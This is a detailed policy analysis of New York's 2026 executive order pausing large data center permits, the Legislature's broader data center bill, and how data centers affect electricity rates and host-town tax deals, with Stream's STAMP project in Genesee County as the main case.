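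Members of the Nation, the Sierra Club and the legislature of neighboring Orleans County urged DEC to lead the new review. DEC left the review with the county agency but called on the agency to study the effects of data centers at the park, according to Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca Nation. The group said on July 14 that the agency was still refusing to do the study more than six months later, in a statement Orleans Hub published as *Allies of the Tonawanda Seneca respond to NY moratorium on data centers* (2026).

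STAMP already has a generic environmental impact statement, completed in January 2012. When a company proposes a project there, the county agency usually takes the lead again and compares the proposal with its findings from that study (Town of Alabama, 2026). The town's planning board has separate findings from 2016, and its form for judging Stream's project against them was still a draft on May 27, 2026 (Town of Alabama, 2026). An old generic study can save time when a new project resembles the projects it was written for. A 500 MW data center is a poor fit for a study from 2012, which may be why DEC wanted a new one.

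Stream's project meets the conditions for the pause, as far as outsiders can tell. It is ten times the cutoff. It would be in a manufacturing park but would not manufacture anything, so the manufacturing exemption does not apply. According to the Allies' statement, Stream's DEC applications were incomplete when Hochul signed the order. If that is correct, DEC has to hold them.

The project's opponents gave this account of the applications. The county agency gave no other account that day, and its spokesperson told WAMC only that its lawyers were reviewing the order. WAMC reported that the pause would "likely" affect the project. In June, the agency's president, Mark Masse, had expected construction to start within weeks. That was optimistic if the state applications were still incomplete in mid-July, unless he meant early site work that needed no discretionary permit.

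Stream did not have its local approvals either. In *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (Global Justice Ecology Project, 2026), the Nation said on November 11 that opponents had delayed the project and that "no votes have yet been granted", apparently meaning that no local body had approved it. Opponents had by then given more than 17 hours of testimony and submitted 3,500 written comments. The Nation did not consider the pause a victory and asked Hochul to stop the data center permanently. It cited the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, which guarantees the Haudenosaunee, the confederacy to which the Seneca belong, the "free use and enjoyment" of their lands.

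The order contains no exception for STAMP, although the headline of a December 4 article in the trade publication Compute Forecast, *New York Banned Data Centers—Except This Massive Project*, suggests one. The article opens by calling Stream's proposal a test of whether the state can influence projects "already moving through local development and permitting processes". That is a reasonable question but not evidence of an exemption, and the opening mentions neither a waiver nor a DEC permit. As of the Nation's November statement, the project was awaiting local votes. Its state applications were on hold if they were still incomplete in July, as the Allies said.

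The headline may reflect that work on the project continues. Local boards can keep reviewing it, and Stream can buy land. The day before Hochul signed the order, the hydrogen company Plug Power announced that it was selling its property at the park to Stream for $142 million, according to WSHU's *Plug Power sells land to Stream Data Centers* (2026). The companies had moved the final deadline for closing the sale to March 31, 2027, because of regulatory issues. "The New York transaction has not stopped," Plug's chief executive, Jose Luis Crespo, said in a video that day. Stream had already committed more than $21 million.

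That deadline falls three and a half months before the pause's first anniversary. If DPS takes the full year, Stream will have to give up the deal, agree on another extension, or complete the purchase without knowing whether it will get its state permits. The pause makes the purchase riskier but does not forbid it.

### Smaller and less advanced projects

DataBank's planned second phase in Orangetown, in Rockland County, would use 15 MW, which on its own is well below the cutoff. The order combines facilities on the same or adjoining sites, so the pause would apply to the expansion only if the rest of the campus could use at least 35 MW.

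Whether the pause affects TeraWulf's project in Lansing, on Cayuga Lake, and the Kenwood proposal in Albany depends on their DEC files. If either project is large enough and had a discretionary application that DEC had not declared complete, the pause suspends it. If the developer had not yet applied, the pause will apply when it does. In that case the pause has not delayed anything yet, and may never do so if the developer needs another year for financing, a grid connection or the town's consent.

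Other large projects had run into trouble before July. In early June, almost six weeks before the order, the developer of a $2 billion data center on River Road in the Town of Tonawanda said that the project was not on hold but that the process was "temporarily delayed" (Kassahun, 2026, in *Developer*). Lysander had adopted its own moratorium in May. The state pause may prolong such delays.

The 635 MW complex near Massena would be more likely to be paused. It is far above the size cutoff, and its hundreds of diesel generators would be hard to cover with a simple registration. The developer would have to wait unless DEC had declared its air permit application complete by July 14.

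### How many projects the pause has stopped

Hochul's figure of 30 pending applications appears to come from NYISO's interconnection queue, since Assemblymember Barrett took a similar figure from NYISO. An application to connect to the grid is separate from an application to DEC for an environmental permit. Many developers join the queue long before they apply to DEC, and some never apply. Hochul's figure and Inside Climate News' 39 don't show that the pause stopped dozens of data centers.

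Most of the projects in the queue probably meet the pause's 50 MW threshold. The 51 large users waiting on May 1 had requested an average of about 250 MW each, although a few very large requests may have raised that average, and some of the 51 were factories. The pause also depends on the status of a project's applications. To count the projects it has held up, DEC would have to list the data centers of 50 MW or more that had discretionary applications pending and incomplete on July 14, and add those that have applied since.

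Bisnow's *Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*, whose headline refers to "dozens of projects" in the "crosshairs", is about the Legislature's bill. The bill's 20 MW cutoff is lower than the order's, so the headline does not show how many projects the order covers.

Dollar figures are even less reliable. In January, Investigative Post reported an estimated cost of more than $10 billion for Stream's STAMP project alone, and by July the figure was $19 billion. A statewide total of $10 billion in halted investment would therefore be too low if it included the project at the July figure, while at the January figure the project could account for the entire total. The pause has not cancelled that spending. Stream could still build if DPS finishes its study and the company gets its permits, and it might have failed to build even without the pause, given the opposition it faced.

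On this evidence, the pause has probably held up one identifiable project, Stream's, and may well have held up others among DEC's pending applications. Stream had no local approval by November, so the pause was not its only obstacle. The order also discourages companies from starting projects in New York. A count of stopped projects would not include a company that chose Ohio or Pennsylvania in August without ever applying in New York. Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Meta and Google among others, called twelve months "far too long" and warned of harm to the state's economy.

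## The Legislature's broader bill and the decision due on it

The Legislature's bill includes its own one-year moratorium, which would apply to smaller data centers than Hochul's pause. Most of the bill consists of permanent rules on electricity, water, wages and payments to host towns, and some of these rules would apply to data centers already operating. In a paper that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in August, Assemblymember Kelles traced the bill to three of her own earlier proposals, as well as a ratepayer-protection bill by Didi Barrett and a bill on benefits for host towns by Yudelka Tapia. The labor rules appear to be new.

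### What the bill would require

The moratorium would cover large data centers, which the bill defines as those with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would bar DEC from giving them any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" for a year after the governor signs it. That includes the routine registrations developers can still get under Hochul's order. Towns could still approve projects, because the ban applies only to DEC.

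After that year, a developer would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC could issue a permit. Residents would get at least 30 days' notice, with details of the project's expected energy use, water use and wastewater. The notice would also list the state and local subsidies the developer had won or applied for. The developer would pay for the hearing, including the state agencies' costs.

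DEC would also have to write a report on data centers across the state. The report would cover subjects that the order doesn't list for its own study, such as electronic waste and the loss of farmland, and include noise measurements from the property line out to half a mile. The public would have at least 120 days to comment on a draft. The final report would be due 18 months after the bill became law, six months after DEC could start issuing permits again. The order is stricter on this point because its pause cannot end until the state's study is done.

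Every electric, gas and water utility would have to put large data centers in a separate service class with its own rates. Customers in that class would pay the full cost of serving them, including new equipment and the utility's return on it. The PSC would also have to make large data centers pay for any rise in commodity prices that they cause. That is harder to calculate than the cost of a substation, because the PSC would have to estimate what power would have cost without the data centers. Utilities would have until June 1, 2030, to put the new classes fully into effect, but the PSC could not approve any other rate change for a utility until it had proposed its new class.

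Other duties would apply to data centers of 5 MW or more, old or new. These data centers would have to get at least a third of their electricity from renewable sources from 2030, two-thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040, and an independent verifier would check compliance each year. The bill lets them meet these percentages by contract and requires on-site renewable generation only as far as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible", although Campbell wrote that it would require data centers to produce their own energy.

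The percentages appear to apply to annual consumption. A data center could meet them by buying enough wind power and still draw on gas plants during a windless heat wave. The requirement would therefore cut emissions more reliably than it would relieve the grid when demand peaks.

Developers building a data center of 5 MW or more would have to either pay prevailing wages (the local rates the state sets for public construction) or sign a labor agreement with the building trades. They would also have to take on apprentices or trainees and use American iron and steel.

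The bill's lowest threshold is 1 MW, roughly the electricity use of 900 homes by Campbell's measure. Data centers of that size or larger would have to meet efficiency goals, which the state's energy research authority would set within a year. The goals could include reusing waste heat. Existing operators would have two years to comply.

Finally, the bill would require new large data centers, and expansions that add 20 MW or more, to fund a program for the host community. The money would go toward heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents; local infrastructure such as broadband and drinking water systems; and measures to protect local waters. The bill sets no dollar amount. The PSC would have to open a proceeding within 90 days to decide how much each community should get.

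### The bill and the order compared

| | Hochul's order | The Legislature's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 MW | 20 MW for the moratorium, rate classes, hearings and host-town programs; 5 MW for renewable power and labor rules; 1 MW for efficiency goals |
| Permits covered | Discretionary DEC permits | All new DEC approvals, including registrations |
| Projects spared | Those with applications that DEC had declared complete before July 14, 2026; sites used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care | Those under construction by the day of signing; renewals and changes to existing permits; manufacturing; research sites under public control |
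| Duration | Until DPS files its final study and findings, with a target of one year | One year from signing for the moratorium; no end date for the other rules |
| Power supply | No renewable requirement; DPS must consider having data centers support new clean power | One-third renewable from 2030, rising to 90 percent from 2040 |
| Legal force | The governor can change or withdraw it alone | Only another law can change or repeal it |

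The bill is broader overall, but it would allow some projects that the order holds up. If a 100 MW data center is already under construction but still needs a wetlands permit, the order pauses the permit unless DEC had declared the application complete by July 14. The bill would exempt that project. If a 100 MW project has a complete application but is not under construction, DEC can approve it under the order but could not under the bill. If Hochul signed the bill and kept her order, developers would have to satisfy both.

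The bill excludes manufacturing, as well as research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls, but it has no exemption for hospitals or private universities. A private university with a 20 MW computing center would be subject to the moratorium. DLA Piper writes that both measures exempt facilities used for education and medical care, but the bill's text does not support that.

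The bill's rules would also be harder to undo than an executive order, which lasts only as long as the governor wants to keep it. Blakeman opposed the pause and could have ended it on his first day as governor. To repeal a statute, the Legislature has to pass another one, and the governor has to sign it or two-thirds of each house has to override a veto.

An order also has less reach than a law. Hochul can direct state agencies, but she cannot use an order to make private companies buy renewable power or pay prevailing wages. Some of the bill's aims do not need a new law. The PSC already regulates electric rates and could create a rate class for data centers, and that decision would stand if the order were withdrawn. But a later commission could reverse it, which the bill would not allow. Kelles cited permanence as a main reason to sign the bill, saying it "would put many of these protections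 into law".

A statute would also remove the doubt about whether a governor may suspend permit processing on her own authority. Legislators could still change it, however, and the 2030 deadline for the new rate classes would give opponents several legislative sessions to weaken them.

### A 30 MW data center

Suppose a company wants to build a 30 MW data center on its own site upstate and needs a DEC air permit for its backup generators. The data center would use about as much electricity as 27,000 homes. Hochul's order does not apply because the project is below 50 MW. DEC can process the application now, and if the town agrees, the company can start building in 2027.

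If Hochul signed the bill on December 31, 2026, DEC could not issue the permit until the end of 2027, unless the company had started construction by the day she signed. The company could hold its public hearing during the wait, and would need to hold it by the end of September 2027 to get a permit on the first possible day. It might then start building before DEC published its report, which would not be due until the end of June 2028.

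The company would also have to pay prevailing wages and fund a program for the town. At full power, the data center would use about 263,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. About 88,000 would have to come from renewable sources from 2030, 175,000 from 2035 and 237,000 from 2040. Its separate electric rate might not take effect until June 2030, when the data center could already have been open for a year or more.

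Projects this small probably account for few of the megawatts in the interconnection queue, since the average request is about 250 MW. The lower threshold may matter more for projects that companies have not yet designed. A developer can avoid the pause under the order by building at 49 MW, but under the bill it would have to stay below 20 MW, which is too small for most large AI projects.

### The campaign for a signature

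Gonzalez chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. When she introduced the bill, she presented the alternative as doing nothing while new data centers risked raising utility bills and "straining our energy grid", according to the New York State Senate's *NYS Senator Kristen Gonzalez Omnibus Data Centers Bill* (2026). Hochul's order weakened that argument because the state had now acted, so supporters had to show why the order was not enough.

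Kelles argued that data centers below 50 MW can still do significant economic and environmental harm. She also objected that the order directs DPS only to consider ways to protect ratepayers, while the bill would require separate rates for electricity and water. Public Citizen, a national consumer advocacy group, said Hochul "should not have bypassed" the bill and criticized her for abandoning its 90 percent renewable target.

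New York's environmental groups mostly treated the order as a first step. Alliance for Green Economy's *Governor Hochul Signs First In Nation Pause on Data Center Permits* welcomed it as protection for some communities and asked Hochul to sign the bill to protect more communities. Earthjustice said the order would protect New Yorkers, "especially combined with" the bill. The New York League of Conservation Voters was warmer, and its president, Julie Tighe, called the order "a thoughtful step" in a statement.

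The campaign continued through the summer. In late July, lawmakers still wanted a role in answering voters' concerns, according to *NY Democratic lawmakers, environmental groups continue push for data center rules* (French, 2026). *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) covered the senator's renewed appeal on August 28. A few days later, *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) reported that about 200 people had gathered to urge her to sign it in Lansing, where TeraWulf wants to build beside Cayuga Lake. If DEC had declared TeraWulf's applications complete before July 14, the order would not stop the permits, but the bill would, provided construction had not begun.

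Gonzalez renewed her push for the bill a week after the election, when there was a public discussion in Rochester about proposed data centers in the region, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026). She spoke at another rally on December 2.

### The case against the bill

In October Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, told Campbell that the group preferred Hochul's approach to the Legislature's. She called the order "a pretty moderate position" that tried to find a way forward. Tech:NYC had criticized the length of the order's pause in July, so its later support is best read as a preference for the order over the bill. Its members, which include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, have a clear commercial interest in that choice. The order delays the largest projects and leaves the permanent rules open to negotiation with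 state agencies, while the bill would write many of the costs into law.

Business groups had objected to those costs before Hochul issued her order. Ken Pokalsky of the Business Council of New York State called the bill's mandates "expansive and unworkable" and predicted significant economic harm, according to Inside Climate News' *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*. The renewable requirement is the most vulnerable to this criticism because it would fix percentages through 2040 before DEC had finished its report, and companies could not be sure of finding enough renewable power to buy. The separate rate class is easier to defend, since lawmakers can decide that data centers should cover their own costs without waiting for a study of noise or water.

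Ed Nadeau, president of the New York State Pipe Trades Association, opposed only the moratorium. His members had trained for years to build and maintain data centers, and he feared they would lose a year of work. "We want these jobs," he said. Gonzalez answered that data centers cost a lot to build and run for the number of jobs they create, according to News From The States. That is a fair argument against subsidizing them, but it is little help to a pipefitter who would otherwise be working on one. The bill's wage rules would help construction workers once permits resumed, unless the developers had gone to another state.

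### Sign, veto or amend

Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. She had taken no position by October 27 and had not announced a decision by December 5. The Legislature passed more than 750 bills in its 2026 session, according to *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul* (Hughes, 2026), and the governor calls them up in batches. While the Legislature is formally in session, she has ten days after a bill reaches her, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. If she does neither, it becomes law.

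Clark (2026) reported in *Full list* that Hochul signed 40 of the 61 bills in her November batch and vetoed the other 21. The data center bill had apparently not reached her by December 2, when Dalban described it as "making its way to the governor's desk".

Signing the bill as it stands would start a new one-year moratorium. If Hochul signed in late December, the moratorium would run until late December 2027, more than five months past the order's target. Signing would also satisfy the campaigners but cause a dispute with the construction unions and the technology industry.

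**A veto** would leave the order in force and let Hochul's agencies set the permanent rules. In July, Hodgson Russ inferred that a veto was likely because Hochul had issued the order instead of acting on the bill. WAMC reported the same month that Assembly Speaker Heastie did not think she meant to veto it.

A more recent veto gives the bill's supporters some reason to worry. On November 20 Hochul rejected another Gonzalez bill, which would have required AI services to warn users that the services' answers might be wrong. It had passed almost unanimously, and trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against it, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Hochul objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", a complaint she could also make about fixed renewable percentages. Her other main objection, that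 the warnings might violate free-speech protections, has no obvious relevance to data centers.

As a middle course, Hochul could sign the bill after legislative leaders agree to pass changes to it in the next session. She did something similar in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Tech:NYC (2025) praised the result for largely matching California's law. She could also veto the bill, as she did that month with a health privacy bill. Tech:NYC (2025) described that veto as "the right call".

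The moratorium might be the easiest part of the data center bill to bargain away. Hochul already has a pause of her own, and the construction unions objected to the bill's moratorium while welcoming or accepting its other provisions. A version without it could keep the separate rates and the labor rules. That version would help Tech:NYC and the Business Council less, because their members would still face permanent costs. Axios reported that Hochul wants to repeal the sales tax exemptions for data centers. She needs the Legislature's votes to do that, which also gives her a reason to bargain.

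If Hochul vetoed the bill in the last days of the year, lawmakers would have little time to override her, because the Legislature's two-year term ends on December 31. They would have to return to Albany almost at once and keep nearly all the votes that had passed the bill. It received 102 votes in the Assembly and 44 in the Senate, and an override requires 100 and 42. Without an override, the sponsors would have to introduce a new bill in January.

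## Who would pay for the power, and what host towns would get

Whatever Hochul does with the Legislature's bill, the PSC will have to decide what data centers pay for electricity. A New York electric bill consists mainly of a supply charge for the electricity itself and a delivery charge for the lines and substations that carry it. A large data center can raise or lower both charges.

### How one customer changes everyone's bill

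Most delivery costs are fixed. A utility spends about the same on a line however much electricity its customers use, and it spreads that cost over the electricity it sells. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs and sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year. Its customers pay an average of $100 per megawatt-hour for delivery. A 230 MW data center running around the clock would add about 2 million megawatt-hours to those sales. The average would fall to about $92 if serving the data center added $100 million a year to the utility's costs, and rise to about $108 if it added $300 million. It would stay at $100 if the added cost were $200 million, which is what the data center would pay at the old rate.

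If the PSC set the data center's rate too low, households could pay more even while the average price fell. Large users usually pay much less per megawatt-hour than households, partly because they take power at high voltage and bypass much of the local network, so adding one can lower the average.

The example also assumes that the data center stays. Utilities recover the cost of a substation over decades. If the data center closed after a few years, the $100 million a year for its equipment would remain, and the other customers would pay $110 per megawatt-hour, more than they paid before it came. In February, Senator Krueger gave this risk as a reason for a moratorium, warning of a bubble that could "leave New York utility customers footing a huge bill" (quoted in Heaney (2026), *Data center deal wrong on so many levels*).

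Something similar has already happened in Genesee County, though with taxpayers' money. Plug Power was going to pay for a 600 MW substation at STAMP, then dropped its plans there. According to Investigative Post's *STAMP data center could jack up power bills* (2025), the state let the county's development agency put a $56 million grant toward the substation instead. The agency began talking to data center companies partly to finish the substation and recoup the grant.

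Supply costs work differently because, in New York's wholesale market, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour generally sets the price for everyone buying in that hour. If a new data center brings a costlier plant into use, it can raise everyone else's price too. New Yorkers use roughly 150 million megawatt-hours a year, so an increase of $1 per megawatt-hour would cost them about $150 million a year if it applied to every purchase. Utilities also pay power plants to be available at peak times, and the price of this capacity rises as reserves shrink.

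High prices should eventually attract new power plants, which would limit the increase, but some data centers can open well before the plants do.

### What happened to prices elsewhere

In a 2025 analysis, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, and the consulting firm Brattle compared changes in electricity use and retail prices across the states between 2019 and 2024. On average, a 10 percent increase in use was associated with a price reduction of about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. This fits the idea that higher sales spread fixed costs over more kilowatt-hours.

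But this is a correlation, and some of the causation may run the other way, because companies with large power needs look for places where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Most of the period also came before the rush of AI projects, when many grids had spare capacity, so utilities could sell more power without building much.

The situation is very different in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states, including New Jersey and Pennsylvania, and Washington, D.C. Utilities there buy capacity through auctions. PJM's independent market monitor recalculated the results without existing and forecast data centers, leaving everything else the same. For the year beginning in June 2025, it attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion in capacity costs to data centers. It attributed another $7.3 billion and $6.5 billion to them in the next two auctions, even though a cap held prices down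 in both. The total for the three auctions was $23.1 billion, nearly half of what buyers paid for capacity.

The monitor's method probably overstates the long-run effect because it assumes a fixed supply of power plants. If demand and prices had been lower, owners might have closed more plants. Some of the forecast data centers may also never open, but customers will still have paid for the capacity to serve them.

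The two results are compatible because extra demand costs little to serve when a grid has spare capacity and much more when it does not. New York is outside PJM and has its own capacity market, so PJM's dollar figures can't be applied there. But NYISO expected only 417 MW to spare at the summer 2026 peak and has since projected a shortage from 2033. PJM's experience is therefore the more relevant one for large data centers arriving in the next few years.

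There are few estimates for New York itself. The experts Investigative Post consulted in December 2025 thought the 500 MW project at STAMP could raise household and business bills, but did not say by how much. Jessica Azulay of the Alliance for a Green Economy said the project would drive up demand across the state, which might lead companies to build more generators or run more expensive ones when demand peaks.

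The county agency's president, Mark Masse, disagreed, saying in June that it had "already been established" that the project would have no effect on residential bills (Rivers, 2026, *State Legislature expected to pass moratorium on new data centers*). Masse may be right about the local equipment, since Stream has offered to pay for it. But the project could still raise supply prices, because it alone would use more power than the state's entire expected margin for summer 2026. Upstate New York has more spare generation than the New York City area, which could limit any increase.

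### Charges in force and charges under study

Under New York's existing "beneficiary pays" principle, new customers cover the cost of grid upgrades that directly benefit them, according to the New York Public Service Commission's *Order Instituting Proceeding and Soliciting Comments* (2026). State regulations require customers to pay the installation cost of new facilities, including upgrades that a utility identifies while studying their connection. A data center that needs its own substation should therefore have to pay for it regardless of Hochul's order.

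The rule is less useful where the benefit is shared or indirect. A utility may reinforce a regional line because of several data centers, a factory and ordinary growth, and each customer can say that the others made the work necessary. The rule also doesn't address higher wholesale prices. It can also be unfair to a developer who pays for a big upgrade that later arrivals use for free. In 2021, the PSC addressed that problem for small power sources, such as solar projects, by making everyone who benefits share the cost. It is considering whether the lessons apply to large users.

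The state has one working example of special rates. Some upstate towns and villages run their own electric utilities, which receive a limited amount of cheap hydropower from the state-owned New York Power Authority (NYPA). When customers use more than that, the utility buys more expensive power and spreads the cost among everyone, so a single cryptocurrency mine could raise bills for a whole village. In 2018 the PSC let these utilities charge such users separate rates, with protections for other customers against the cost of the extra power. The problem was unusually easy to measure for these utilities because they could see how much power they had to buy above their allocation.

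Hochul's plan to make data centers "bring their own power" or pay a premium would go further. Her July press release, published in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, said the PSC's proceeding "will require" one or the other. The PSC's order says only that the commission "may consider" requirements such as customer-supplied generation or storage, cuts in use when the grid is strained, long-term contracts and extra charges. In early October the state had still not announced rates, formulas or starting dates, according to *Hochul highlights data center permit pause, plans to protect utility customers* (2026).

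Those details would determine how well such a rule protected ratepayers. A data center with its own gas plant would put little pressure on the grid while the plant ran, but someone would have to keep backup power available in case it broke down. A premium would help other customers only if it were large enough and the PSC credited the money to their bills or spent it on supply they would otherwise have paid for. An extra $5 per megawatt-hour from a 500 MW data center running at full power would raise about $22 million a year, which would not make up for a $1 per megawatt-hour increase in the statewide price.

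Hochul's order also tells DPS to consider a New York Grid Acceleration Fund. Data centers would pay into it upfront, and the money could go toward grid improvements and new clean power. The fund could include an insurance pool against stranded assets, meaning equipment that a utility built for a customer who then left or never arrived. Separately, DPS must consider having data centers pay for new clean generation or batteries dedicated to their own use.

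An insurance pool works best when members fail one at a time. If demand for AI computing fell sharply, several data centers might close in the same year and leave the pool short. Long-term contracts with minimum payments would put more of the risk on each company, provided it had the assets to pay or had posted collateral. The PSC has long-term contracts on its list, so it could combine them with a pool.

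A working group on connecting data centers to the grid is to examine the gap in the current rule. According to Davis Polk, it will address how "beneficiary pays" should apply to network upgrades and to resource adequacy, which means having enough generation to meet peak demand. Applying the principle to resource adequacy would be a considerable change, because data centers would then help pay for the power plants they make necessary as well as the wires. The order called for a report to the PSC by October 12, but the PSC would have to adopt the group's recommendations before they could affect rates.

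Here is how the main measures stood in the autumn of 2026.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| "Beneficiary pays" for direct grid upgrades | In force |
| Special rates for power-hungry users at some municipal utilities | In force |
| Bring their own power or pay a premium | The PSC is developing rules; no rates or dates |
| Grid Acceleration Fund and insurance pool | DPS must consider them |
| Dedicated clean power or batteries | DPS must consider requiring data centers to fund them |
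| "Beneficiary pays" for generation | A subject for the working group |
| Repeal of the sales tax exemptions | Hochul's proposal; needs the Legislature |
| Community Investment Framework | Published; voluntary |

The headline of Hochul's press release said the one-year pause would "ensure New Yorkers are not paying" for the build-out, but the pause by itself only delays new projects and any costs they would bring. Whether ratepayers bear those costs afterward depends on rules the PSC has yet to write. The PSC's secretary can extend the February deadline for DPS's proposals, and the public can comment on them before the commission decides.

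Krueger worried that residents might not recognize the importance of such a technical proceeding, according to *New York data center review will examine utility costs*.

Federal regulators could also set some of the rules. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission asked for comments on a proposal to claim authority over how large electricity users connect to high-voltage lines. It had not issued a formal rule when the PSC opened its proceeding in February.

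### The sales tax exemption

Companies building data centers in New York can also get relief from sales tax, which can be a large saving for a business that may spend billions of dollars on servers. Much of this relief comes through industrial development agencies, local public bodies that can extend their tax-exempt status to private projects. These agencies can waive the state's share of the tax as well as the local share, so county officials can give away revenue that would have gone to the state.

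Rockland County, north of New York City, has used these tax breaks heavily. *NY subsidies for Rockland County data centers top $320M, report says* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes a study by Reinvent Albany, a group that monitors state government, which counted at least $321 million in tax exemptions and discounted power for 11 data centers since 2013. The data centers created the equivalent of 298 full-time jobs, at a cost of about $1.08 million each. One deal, covered in Truthout's *A data center is getting a 77 million tax break*, gave JPMorganChase a $77 million tax break for a project with one promised job. Steven Porath, the head of Rockland's development agency, said the deal would pay off and supplied a cost-benefit analysis.

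Reinvent Albany also found that the Rockland data centers paid $12.88 per megawatt-hour for electricity, against $244 for the average New York household. Some of that gap would exist without a subsidy, because delivering power to thousands of homes costs more than delivering it to one large building. But the gap is so large that it clearly also reflects NYPA's cheap power.

Hochul plans to ask the Legislature next session to repeal the sales tax exemptions, but it is unclear which data centers would lose them. Her press release refers to exemptions for "massive data centers", while Khalifeh reports that she committed to ending all sales tax abatements for data centers. The difference would matter in Rockland, where DataBank's whole campus is under 50 MW, according to its lawyer in RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers*. Lawmakers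 would also have to decide whether to honor exemptions that local agencies had already granted.

Repeal would raise money for the state and local governments if data centers kept coming, but it would lower electric bills only if lawmakers spent the revenue on that. Opponents of repeal can argue that companies would build in states that still offer the tax break. The director of state and local policy at the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration, told Investigative Post that the subsidies are unnecessary because technology companies need the buildings anyway. That argument is stronger for the country as a whole than for one county, since an 8 percent tax on servers may still affect where a company builds.

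### A million dollars per megawatt

On September 15, Empire State Development published the Community Investment Framework that Hochul had ordered in July. It recommends that towns ask for at least $1 million in local investment for every megawatt a data center would demand (Ward, 2026, *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers*). For a 50 MW data center, that would be at least $50 million. The agency's president, Hope Knight, said data centers "are not major local job generators", so towns needed other ways to share in their value.

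The framework published in September is a voluntary template. *New York urges $1 million community investment per data center megawatt* (2026) notes that the framework's benchmark is neither a tax nor a mandatory fee. A town can ask for more or settle for less, and a developer can refuse. When the agency released an outline in July, Hodgson Russ' *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) found it unclear whether the framework would become part of state regulations.

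A town's bargaining power comes mainly from its ability to turn the project down. That power is weaker if the developer can get a better deal in the next town. A common benchmark helps because it makes neighboring towns more likely to ask for similar amounts. It should help small towns most. Hochul said in October that places with part-time staff can struggle to negotiate with large technology companies. Hodgson Russ described the benchmark sums as significantly higher than those in typical agreements with host towns.

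The money could go into a fund that the town administers. Suggested uses include roads, sewers, schools, child care, affordable housing and job training. The guidance also encourages towns to:

- compare the project's demands for land, water and power with its jobs and tax payments before negotiating
- limit nondisclosure agreements to trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information
- ask for annual public reports on employment, energy and water use
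- seek further commitments if the data center expands

According to *New York State recommends demanding AI data centers pay $1 million* (Morales, 2026), towns should also plan for maintenance costs and the possibility that the owner abandons the site. Reinvent Albany had urged the state to steer the money toward measures that benefit the whole community, and its *Recommendations for ESD’s Community Investment Framework for Governor’s Data Center Moratorium* (2026) warned against "goodies to buy off individual residents".

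Morales reported that the proposal could bring towns more than $9 billion. That would require more than 9,000 MW of data centers to open and all of them to pay the full amount. NYISO forecasts at most about 2,880 MW of large users by 2040, some of them factories, which would put the total below $2.9 billion.

### The sums at STAMP

Under the guidance, Stream's 500 MW project in Genesee County would owe its hosts $500 million. Stream made its offer before the guidance existed. The project's state permits appear to be on hold. In March, more than 300 people packed the fire hall in the town of Alabama for a hearing on the tax breaks Stream wanted. *Hearing on incentives for massive data center at STAMP shows strong opposition* (Rivers, 2026) gives the figures.

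| Item | Amount | Who gives it up or receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales tax exemption | $1.43 billion | Given up half by the state and half locally | As Stream or its tenant buys taxable goods |
| Mortgage tax exemption | $31 million | Given up half by the state and half locally | When the project borrows |
| Payments in place of property tax, and a one-time town payment | $285.8 million | County, town and school district | Over 30 years |
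| Sales tax on electricity | $270 million | Genesee County, which passes 14 percent to the city of Batavia | Over 30 years |
| Project fees | $146 million | The county's development agency | If the project goes ahead |
| Fire district fees | $5 million | Town fire district | Over 30 years |

The last four rows total about $707 million, which the agency advertises as "about $700 million" in municipal revenue. A fifth of that is the agency's own fees, which it said it would spend on economic development in the county. But it would earn those fees only if it approved a project that it was also responsible for reviewing.

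Subtracting $707 million from the $1.46 billion in tax breaks would be misleading, because the costs and payments would fall to different governments in different years. The local governments would give up about $732 million, most of it while the company was buying and installing equipment, but they would receive most of the $707 million slowly. At a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the local payments would be worth about $425 million today, even if the agency got all its fees at once. The state would also give up about $732 million. Its clearest return would be its half of the sales tax on Stream's electricity, about $9 million a year, based on the estimate in *Stream Data Center at STAMP offers ‘generational revenue’ for Genesee County* (Rivers, 2026).

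These comparisons count the exempted taxes as lost revenue, which is correct only if Stream would build without the tax breaks. If it would go elsewhere, the exemptions cost the governments nothing in cash, and Genesee County would lose Stream's payments by refusing the tax breaks. Nobody outside the company can be sure which it would do. The best deal for the public would be the smallest tax break that still brought the project, and the rapid growth of Stream's request gives some reason to doubt that the county had found that minimum.

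In early February, Stream planned to invest $11 billion and wanted $744 million in tax breaks. By March 19, the project had grown to nearly $20 billion and the tax breaks had almost doubled. The agency's expected fees rose from about $83 million to $146 million. The promised payments to the county, town and school district stayed at about $285 million, and the number of permanent jobs at 125.

That works out to about $11.7 million in tax breaks for each permanent job. PPG's *We know a lot about bad tax breaks in Western New York* (2026), a submission to the March hearing by a Buffalo research group, cited the figure and noted that this might be the most expensive subsidy package in the country's history. The calculation leaves out construction, which would employ 1,200 people over five years and pay them $505 million. Those jobs are the main attraction for Batavia's carpenters, but a county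 thinking about the next 30 years may find it more useful to compare the project with Edwards Vacuum, a manufacturer at the same park that would employ 600 people and use 7 MW, according to Investigative Post.

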